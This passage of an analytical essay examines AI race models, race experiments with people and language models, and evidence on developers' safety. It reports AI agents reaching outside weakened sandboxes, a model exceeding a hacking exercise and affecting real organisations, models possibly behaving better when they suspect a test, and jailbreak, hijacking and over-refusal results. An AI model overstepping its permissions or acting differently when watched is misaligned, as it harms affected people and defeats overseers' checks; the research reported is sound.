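Rules that bind every lab in one country still leave foreign developers free to continue. With a follower that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast, Gan estimates a global catastrophe probability of 80 percent if both countries race. The table shows what happens when the leader acts alone:

| Leading country's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries finish |
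|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its capability research and raises safety from 5% to 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Allows only older models to help with research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

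If we ignore the follower, the last two policies both lower the risk from the leader's own systems, the ceiling from 75 to 65 percent and the rule about older models from 75 to 68 percent. But both slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable. The leader therefore works with very dangerous systems for longer, while the unrestrained follower draws close to the same level. An early pause or a steady limit on research puts more of the delay in the period when the systems are less dangerous.

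In this model, a cautious leader can raise total risk without losing its lead. The follower never overtakes under the ceiling, but its contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. A leader that raises safety spending at its customers' expense avoids this problem because it doesn't slow down.

Most of these benefits depend on the middle column's optimistic assumption that the first country to finish the process also makes the other's systems safe, perhaps by using its own AI to intervene. If the follower instead completes its own development, even a year's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The leader then also needs the follower to be more careful. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the risk after the pause would be 62 percent. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47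 percent.

### The number of rivals and their resources

A leader's caution should matter less when many firms are competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share into speed rather than safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and the conditional risk (the chance of catastrophe given that AGI arrives) rises.

In other models, too, risk mostly rises with the number of teams. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent if enmity is 1, abilities range from 0 to 1 and every team knows every team's ability. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

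Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms at which the effect of giving every firm more resources reverses. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI, and extra resources lower the conditional risk. Above it, firms expect to lose from AGI on average but race anyway, and extra resources raise the risk. According to a summary by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), they race because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms and lower it when there are many.

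In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A public AI project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. This result is more encouraging than Gan's but compatible with it, because the labs in Gan's model also slow down when one holds back, though not by nearly enough to replace a common rule.

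| Model | When a leader's caution helps | What limits or defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its lead is large compared with enmity | A close rival overtakes by cutting safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck matters, or the rival knows it is far behind | Rivals learn they are close in a decisive race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The hazard is high, or it is moderate and the follower will also slow down | The hazard is low, safety is far behind, or firms can hide their progress |
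| Roussel and colleagues | Both states fear catastrophe enough to pause | A less worried laggard races while the leader pauses |
| Gan, rival labs | One lab's restraint lowers risk somewhat | The other labs keep most of their speed |
| Gan, rival countries | The leader slows early and uses the time for safety research | It slows late, or the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
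| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The leader's commitment is credible | More firms push one another towards speed |

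## Experiments on whether falling behind makes people and AI models take risks

Several of the race models predict that a laggard with a fair chance of winning will take risks that a leader would refuse. Researchers can test this prediction by paying volunteers to compete and watching what they do when they fall behind.

### Contests in which only first place pays

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put Norwegian students into groups of three and gave each student 100 units of experimental money in each of nine rounds. The students could bet any part of it on a lottery. Each bet had a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times the stake. At the end, the richest member of each group won 600 kroner, then about $108, while the other two got only a small fee for taking part.

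When students saw their rivals' results after every round, those in front bet 47 units on average and those behind bet 68. This comparison could mislead if one group had more habitual gamblers. After controlling for each student's sex and previous bet, Eriksen and Kvaløy estimate that leaders still bet about 41 units less, and that students bet more the further behind they were.

The pattern was less consistent among students who had to fix their bets for three rounds at a time. Those who were behind bet more than the leaders in the last three rounds. They bet less than the leaders in the middle three, but that difference could be due to chance.

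A laggard in this contest loses nothing if a bet fails, because second and third place pay the same. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, a failed gamble can cause a disaster, which is worse than losing the race. The students' behavior therefore shows that people gamble when they are behind and have nothing more to lose, which is the case where the prediction is most likely to hold.

People who fall behind may take more risk even when no money depends on their rank. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Ranking people by performance was enough to make underperforming professionals take more risk, while students responded only to tournament incentives.

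The size of the gap also matters. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that players in a two-person contest mostly behaved as theory predicts. Their risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When gambles are linked this way, a leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble. In the theoretical model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower takes the risky option however poor its return, until the leader is so far ahead that the follower drops out. Eriksen and Kvaløy's students saved nothing by dropping out, so their contest can't show how large a lead would make a follower quit.

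### People in an imitation AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a game closer to the race models. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in each round, whatever the rival did.

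At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

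The results supported none of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting data. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both conditions. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't. In the 10 percent condition, which they added later, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference.

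Participants were not doing what was best for them as a pair. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. But a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe can expect only about 5, so neither gains by being the only one to choose Safe.

The findings about position in the race are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their registered hypotheses had failed, so the findings are more likely to be due to chance. The regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and a positive coefficient means people were more likely to choose Unsafe. The table shows the fullest version of the analysis, with and without an adjustment for what each player did in the first round.

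| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead, if both players last chose Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player's own last choice was Unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) |

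In the right-hand column, each step ahead lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter if both players have just chosen Safe. This is the main statistical support for the claim that falling behind makes people reckless, and it is too weak to justify the paper's title. The effect is barely significant, and only with the first-round adjustment. It also seems to reverse when a player has just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, since adding the two coefficients gives a small positive number. In simpler regressions, where position has the same effect in every situation, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference isn't significant.

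Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the paper's title, because the rules make it nearly inevitable. Choosing Unsafe is the only way to gain ground, so whoever has chosen it more often is ahead. Leaders therefore tend to be people who favor Unsafe, which can hide a tendency for the same person to choose it less often once ahead. Adjusting for the first-round choice removes some of this bias, which may be why the effect of position is clearer with the adjustment. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would remove more of it.

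There is better evidence that players respond to a rival's last move. If a player had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, the rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of the player choosing Unsafe next by about 80 percent. This result depends somewhat on the method. When Fernández Domingos and Han let each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient for this effect fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057).

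This copying may matter more for the argument about catching up than the result on position. In the race model, there are cases where tied players hold back only if each expects the other to do the same. The regression coefficients imply that when players were about level, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high after both had chosen Unsafe as after both had chosen Safe. So a laggard that catches up by taking risks may end up in a tie where neither side is used to holding back.

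### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, so the rules match closely. Most of the seven are their makers' smaller and cheaper models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
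| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People also varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people. Three mostly cautious patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records, and two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its records fit none.

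The models responded to falling behind in different ways. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. When its instructions described the company's executive as inclined to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal has the same cause as the problem in the human data, because a copy of the model that has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to be leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

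Claude Opus 5's races provide little evidence about the effects of falling behind. The model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so two copies racing each other usually made the same choice, which keeps them level.

Instructions affected the models' choices far more than their position in the race did. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model they tested this way. An AI agent that makes decisions for a company in a race may therefore take as much risk as its instructions encourage, whether the company is ahead or behind.

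It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the table may well do better. Pham and colleagues conclude that the models share no single strategy, and that researchers should check whether a model can follow a game before describing its choices as strategic or safety-conscious. They call their findings exploratory.

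### What the games can and cannot test

The imitation AI race gives players who fall behind a strong reason to take risks. If both players choose Unsafe most of the time for nine rounds, the winner ends up with roughly 118 units and the loser with 18, while a winner who suffers a setback gets nothing. Losing is then about 85 percent as bad as a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.85 in the race model.

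But a laggard in this game can have another reason to choose Unsafe. Losers never face the setback, so someone who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. The choice alone therefore doesn't show whether a player who is behind is desperate to catch up or has given up. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player may even do best by deliberately staying half a step behind a rival who chooses Unsafe.

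The games can't show whether a player that catches up becomes safer at equal capability, because the players' knowledge doesn't grow. An Unsafe step adds the same risk no matter who takes it or how long they have been playing. A laggard can catch up only by choosing Unsafe more often than its rival from then on, which normally raises its own risk. In the race model, a laggard catches up by learning instead.

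The setback also falls only on the player who took the risk, so a leader has no reason to rush to stop a reckless rival, unlike in the race model, where it might.

### An experiment that would test the claim about catching up

A better test would use a task that people can learn, such as running a simulated chemical plant. Higher output would earn more but make the plant harder to control. The experimenters would randomly assign people to either twenty minutes or two hours of training.

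In the first stage, each participant would run the simulated plant alone at the same output, set near the highest that a briefly trained person can manage. If the fully trained group had fewer accidents, that would show that greater knowledge had made the same performance safer. The result would apply only to similar tasks, because the simulator's designer decides how much there is to learn.

In the second stage, pairs would race to reach a production target, and each player could choose any output. An accident at either plant would end the race and leave both players with nothing. The winner would get £20. The loser would get £2 in some races and £10 in others, which correspond to enmities of 0.9 and 0.5. The experimenters would compare three kinds of pair:

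- Both players have the full training.
- One has the full training and the other the brief one.
- One has the full training, while the other has the brief one plus a copy of the control settings that a fully trained operator uses at high output.

If catching up makes a race safer when enmity is high, the first kind of pair should have fewer accidents than the second when the loser gets £2. When the loser gets £10, the difference should be small or reversed. If training prevented accidents in the first stage but not in the second, the players would have used their extra skill to raise output. The third kind of pair would show what happens when a laggard copies a capability without the knowledge behind it.

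The number of pairs needed depends on how much fully trained players hold back. If the chance of an accident fell from 41 to 7 percent, as in the worked example of the race model, about 25 pairs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. If it fell only from 29 to 22 percent, as in the variation where the stronger version has a bigger advantage, it would take about 600 of each.

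## Tests of AI systems over time and across developers

The chemical-plant experiment would separate what people know from how much risk they choose to take. Tests of real AI models separate the two less cleanly, but the argument is now mostly about AI. Some tests follow one developer's models over time, and others compare a leading developer's model with one from a developer that reached a similar level of capability later.

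These tests cover two kinds of safety. Misuse safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Alignment means that the model itself does what its developer and users intend. A model can be good at refusing dangerous requests and still break rules to finish a harmless task, so progress on misuse is only weak evidence of progress on alignment.

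### The falling cost of a safeguard

Training a language model to behave better once clearly made it perform worse. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. They called this an "alignment tax" and recovered much of the lost performance by mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

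A more recent example is Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs to block help with the most dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safety training that works for many different requests. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version was about as robust in automated tests and needed much less extra computing power.

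According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the updated version still used 23.7 percent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak. The next version, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 percent of requests in real use. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

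Out of 10,000 harmless requests, the 2025 version would have wrongly refused about 38 more than an unprotected model, and the 2026 version would refuse about 5. The new version also needs less computing power, but it's unclear from these figures how much less, because the paper's 40-fold saving is relative to a different design, so we can't divide the old 23.7 percent by 40.

Anthropic's researchers learned more about a safeguard, and the company can now get at least as much protection while giving up less performance. This is the kind of shift we would expect if reaching the same capability later can be safer. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and they concern misuse.

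Comparisons between models of similar capability are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scores about the same as the slightly older Claude Fable 5 on the company's general index of capability (162 against 161). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the newer model's classifiers intervene 85 percent less often. But Anthropic also changed its rules to allow some security work that Fable's classifiers blocked, and Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from looser rules and a less dangerous model, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

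Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, presents a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would make this a real gain, but outsiders can't easily check that claim.

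Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of several fairly small models and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering probably does little harm to other abilities in this case because the dangerous knowledge is specialised. Cyber skills are harder to leave out, since finding a security flaw takes much the same ability as fixing one. Mowshowitz judges that on the most worrying tasks Opus 5, even without the extra training, is much closer to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cyberattacks at the time, than to its own predecessor.

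### Newer Claude models in a weakened sandbox

Claude models have improved more strikingly in tests of what they do when breaking a rule would help them finish a job. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave AI agents routine tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They deliberately left weaknesses in the sandboxes and placed something useful outside.

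The French technology site Clubic describes the design in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with an easy-to-find mistake or flaw, so that the test would measure whether a model chose to leave rather than its skill at escaping. Some tasks were impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency but never gave permission to leave. Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios without the protections that customers' versions have.

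Anthropic also published results from more than 1,800 such scenarios when it released Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. The middle column of the table gives these results as Help Net Security reports them. The right column gives the narrower measure that Clubic reports, which counts only uses that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

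| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Clearly misused them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Mythos 5.2 is also the most capable of these models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz estimates from Anthropic's index that Mythos 5.2 is nearly twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. Anthropic therefore improved both performance and behavior, which is a stronger result than better behavior at the same capability.

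Rarer lapses don't guarantee lower risk, because a more capable model can do more damage with each one. In April 2026, Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best aligned so far but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. In the sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 lapsed less than one-twelfth as often as Mythos 5. Its remaining lapses would have to be more than 12 times as harmful on average to cancel out that improvement, which seems unlikely for two models released within about five months of each other.

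The newer models may also behave well because they suspect they are being tested. According to Clubic, the four newest models mentioned this possibility in 43 to 67 percent of the scenarios, compared with 29 to 36 percent for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The researchers don't know whether the newer models' caution comes from this suspicion or from training.

The suspicion that models express can explain at most part of the drop from 39 percent to 3.1 percent. Suppose Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion in 67 percent of scenarios, the top of the range, and always behaved well when it did. All of its lapses would then fall in the other 33 percent, where its rate would be 3.1 ÷ 0.33, or about 9 percent. This is three times the published figure but still far below 39 percent. For suspicion alone to hide an unchanged rate of 39 percent, the model would have to suspect a test in about 92 percent of scenarios.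 This is possible, but the model would often have to suspect a test without saying so.

Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness by examining models' internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from a separate set of audits, in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have nearly the same rate, yet Mythos 5.1 used outside resources about six times as often in the sandbox tests. That suggests something besides test awareness improved, although a model may be more suspicious in one kind of test than in another. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior.

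### What Anthropic learned about a model it had already built

An ideal test of whether a capability gets safer with time would keep the model the same and change only what people know about it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani ran a test close to this, adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. One rule told a model to stop and report when a task needs access it doesn't have. The models then reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often.

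Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios with these instructions, while the newest models did so in about 2 percent or fewer. Knowledge gained after Mythos 5 was finished made it safer, but still much less safe than a newer model with the same instructions. A developer that delays releasing a model in order to learn more may therefore need to retrain or replace it to get most of the benefit of waiting.

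It's also unclear how much of the improvement between models came from the developer understanding what makes a model safer. Clubic reports that the researchers have trouble explaining the improvement. They observed that Mythos 5.2 used outside resources less and less during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. A developer that gets a safer model without knowing why has less reason to expect the next one to be safer too.

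Mythos 5 also turned out to be worse than Anthropic had thought. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set it a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. When Anthropic released the next version, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The new version misbehaved less often than Mythos 5 in the sandbox tests, so the higher estimate reflects better information at least as much as a change in the models.

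Other measures have worsened. Mowshowitz noticed that Mythos 5.2 handles harmful requests somewhat worse than an earlier version did, though most of its scores remain very high and he isn't worried.

He is more critical of how Anthropic judged its own progress. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research, and when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it concluded that the model hadn't reached that threshold. Days earlier, METR had estimated that a slightly stronger internal model was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic's sandbox figures are informative, but the company chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and how to interpret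 them.

### How far behind the followers are

A fair comparison between developers has to match models by capability instead of date. Most followers with public test results release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Its October 2026 estimate for cyber skills, in *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months. UK AISI put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

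Other estimates are longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, compares countries instead of types of release. It estimated that China's best models were roughly eight months behind America's when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

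Followers probably look closer to leaders on public tests than they really are, because developers can prepare for those tests, deliberately or not. A follower's model that appears to match a leader's may therefore be less capable. If it also does less harm, that could be because it is weaker rather than because its developer has learned to make it safe.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese company, placed its open-weight model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. But on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

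### A follower and a leader at the same level

CAISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 also come closest to the central comparison in the race model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged its cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. By July, Anthropic had several stronger models. GLM-5.2 therefore resembles the version that a laggard uses at its limit, and Opus 4.6 resembles a leader's less capable version. CAISI included Opus 4.6 among the American models in its safeguard and security tests, but it mostly describes those models as a group.

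GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards than the American models. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than they did, though less often than other Chinese models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten longer tasks from CAISI that involved developing working attacks on software.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent work for them instead of its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

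These results fit the claim that a more knowledgeable developer runs the same capability more safely, but they don't establish it. CAISI tested the American models with the extra classifiers that their developers provide and GLM-5.2 with none, because people who run a downloaded copy wouldn't have any. This fairly compares what users can get, but not the models themselves. CAISI also tested Opus 4.6 with whatever protection Anthropic offered in July. It would need results for Opus 4.6 as it was in February to find out whether GLM-5.2 reached this level more safely than Opus 4.6 had.

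Followers have improved with time. CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's V3.1, R1 and R1-0528. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, these models gave detailed harmful answers to 95 to 100 percent of requests that used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 resisted known attacks much better, although it comes from a different company and CAISI may have changed its tests.

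A more capable follower doesn't always have better safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within days of its release in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive cyber tasks the testers gave it.

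The testers had switched off the added safeguards on the American models to measure what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards, so an ordinary user might get more help with an attack from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model.

### Grades for the developers themselves

Tests of models miss much of what a developer does about safety, such as planning for emergencies or letting outsiders check its work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on such practices. The table combines the scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A score of 4.3 is an A+, and zero is an F.

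| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The three leading companies score highest. All three Chinese companies scored lower in July than in December, even though their models had become more capable. If catching up in capability brought safer practices, we would expect their scores to rise. Meta's score rose, but that of xAI, another American company, fell by almost half.

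These changes are limited evidence of changes in safety. The July index has 37 indicators instead of 35, and the experts may have become stricter. Ten of the 37 concern sharing information, so a company that does good safety work without publishing it will score badly. The index measures companies' practices, not how often their models cause harm.

Even the leaders scored no higher than a D+ for "existential safety", the category for preparing for the most extreme risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest AI companies have weakened important safety commitments as their models have grown more powerful. A company can improve its safeguards while weakening its commitments, since it may feel less need to promise restraint if it thinks its models are safer. Commercial pressure would also explain the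 weaker commitments.

### Catching up by distillation

A follower can catch up partly by distillation, which means training its own model on another model's outputs. If it trains on a leader's answers to many programming and science problems, its model picks up much of the skill in those answers. The follower doesn't get the leader's classifiers, which run separately from the model, or the leader's monitoring systems and test results. Its model probably also learns little about refusing dangerous requests, because a follower that wants useful answers has no reason to collect refusals.

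Distillation closely resembles the case in the race model where a laggard copies a capability without the knowledge behind it. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, distillation of its models happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce their capabilities without their safeguards. Anthropic also says that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copies, independent measurements of how much safety is lost would be useful.

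In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it had started from. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can therefore erase some of the student's own safety training as well as fail to pass on the teacher's. But R1 had weak safeguards, and a safer teacher might do less damage.

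Distillation may also transfer capability unevenly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of developing software attacks, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks. The best American models did so in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Leaders' safeguards block many of the most dangerous outputs, so a follower would have few such examples to train on. If that's right, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills. But the test results alone can't show whether Moonshot used distillation, and a lack of computing power or relevant training could produce the same gap.

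### What happens after a developer releases the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, users get the whole model, including any training to refuse dangerous requests. But the developer can no longer control how people run it. Users can leave out the classifiers and remove the model's tendency to refuse, so CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

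A developer's work after release also does much less to fix copies of a model that other people control. If Anthropic discovers a serious flaw in Opus 4.6, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Z.ai can respond to such a flaw in GLM-5.2 by publishing a better version, but nobody has to use it.

Open weights let many more researchers study a model and find its problems. Some safeguards also keep working after the weights are released. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data resisted substantial efforts to teach them the removed material, although they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Filtering may therefore be especially valuable for developers who intend to publish their weights, at least where the dangerous knowledge is easy to separate from the rest.

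Downloadable models can also spread a capability far beyond the developers in a race. Everyone who downloads a capable model decides separately how much risk to take with it, and the overall risk may depend most on the most reckless of them.

### Whether followers lack knowledge or motivation

A follower may have weak safeguards because it doesn't know how to build better ones, or because it prefers to spend money and effort elsewhere. If the obstacle is motivation, extra knowledge will improve its safeguards much less than the race model implies.

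Some evidence suggests that developers' motivation matters. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that it was heavily censored in Chinese, at rates similar to DeepSeek R1-0528. Chinese developers evidently know how to restrict what a model will discuss when they have a strong reason to. Anthropic has also published much about how its classifiers work, so some of the relevant knowledge is publicly available.

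Getting a model to avoid a topic is much easier than making it resist determined attempts to get around its training, and published descriptions of classifiers probably leave out a lot of practical experience. The DeepSeek models of 2025 may have been vulnerable to known jailbreaks partly because their developer hadn't learned how to block them.

Political interests affect which comparisons the public sees. NIST's announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek results quoted US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then kept the results internal for months while the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. This is a reason to give more weight to findings that include something favorable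 to the follower, as those on GLM-5.2 do, though it doesn't make the published figures wrong.

The mixed results for GLM-5.2 may also reflect Z.ai's incentives. A hijacked agent harms the customer using it, so Z.ai has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking, and its model resisted hijacking comparatively well. The model was much weaker than its American counterparts at preventing misuse that harms other people, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One model isn't enough to establish a pattern, but if other followers behave the same way, catching up will make their systems safer for their customers well before it makes them safer for everyone else.

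## What happened in aviation and driverless cars

AI developers have had only a few years to catch up with one another. Airlines have carried passengers in jets since 1952, and Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, so these industries have a longer record of leaders and followers. For each case, we can ask whether the later entrant had the leader's knowledge, whether it was under pressure to catch up, and how the risk changed at comparable performance.

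### Jet airliners since the Comet

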